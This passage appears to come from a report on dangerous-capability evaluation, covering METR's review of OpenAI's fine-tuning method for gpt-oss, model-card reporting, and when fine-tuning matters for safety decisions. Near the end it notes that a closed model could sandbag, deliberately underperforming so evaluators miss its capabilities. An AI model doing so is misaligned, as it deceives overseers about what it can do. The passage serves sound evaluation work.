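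OpenAI had an interest in a result that allowed it to release the model, so outside review matters. METR (2025) examined the method and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine of them. One was to report refusals separately from failures of ability, which makes the biology result interpretable. OpenAI told METR that it had set in advance the scores that would put the model in the High category, but it did not share or publish them, so outsiders can't check how close the fine-tuned model came. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

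### Fine-tuning in developers' safety reports

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results for versions fine-tuned for biological and chemical risk and for cybersecurity. Its other results are for the models' default performance unless it states otherwise. Readers comparing scores across the card therefore have to check which version produced each one.

Such testing was apparently rare when a former OpenAI employee wrote *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. According to the post, OpenAI was the only company that had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, and its public reports gave limited evidence that it was doing so. The post appears to predate the gpt-oss study, in which OpenAI clearly followed through on that commitment for one model.

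Testing with fine-tuning matters most for open models, which attackers can fine-tune themselves. But a closed model could still sandbag, and a developer that only prompts it might not notice.

Fine-tuning matters most to a safety decision when a prompted model scores just below the danger threshold. A higher score doesn't change the decision if the prompted model has already crossed the threshold, and even a large gain may not lift a model that is far below over it. A developer with limited time could therefore start with the borderline results, fine-tuning on the best demonstrations it can get and reporting separately how much of any gain came from removing refusals.
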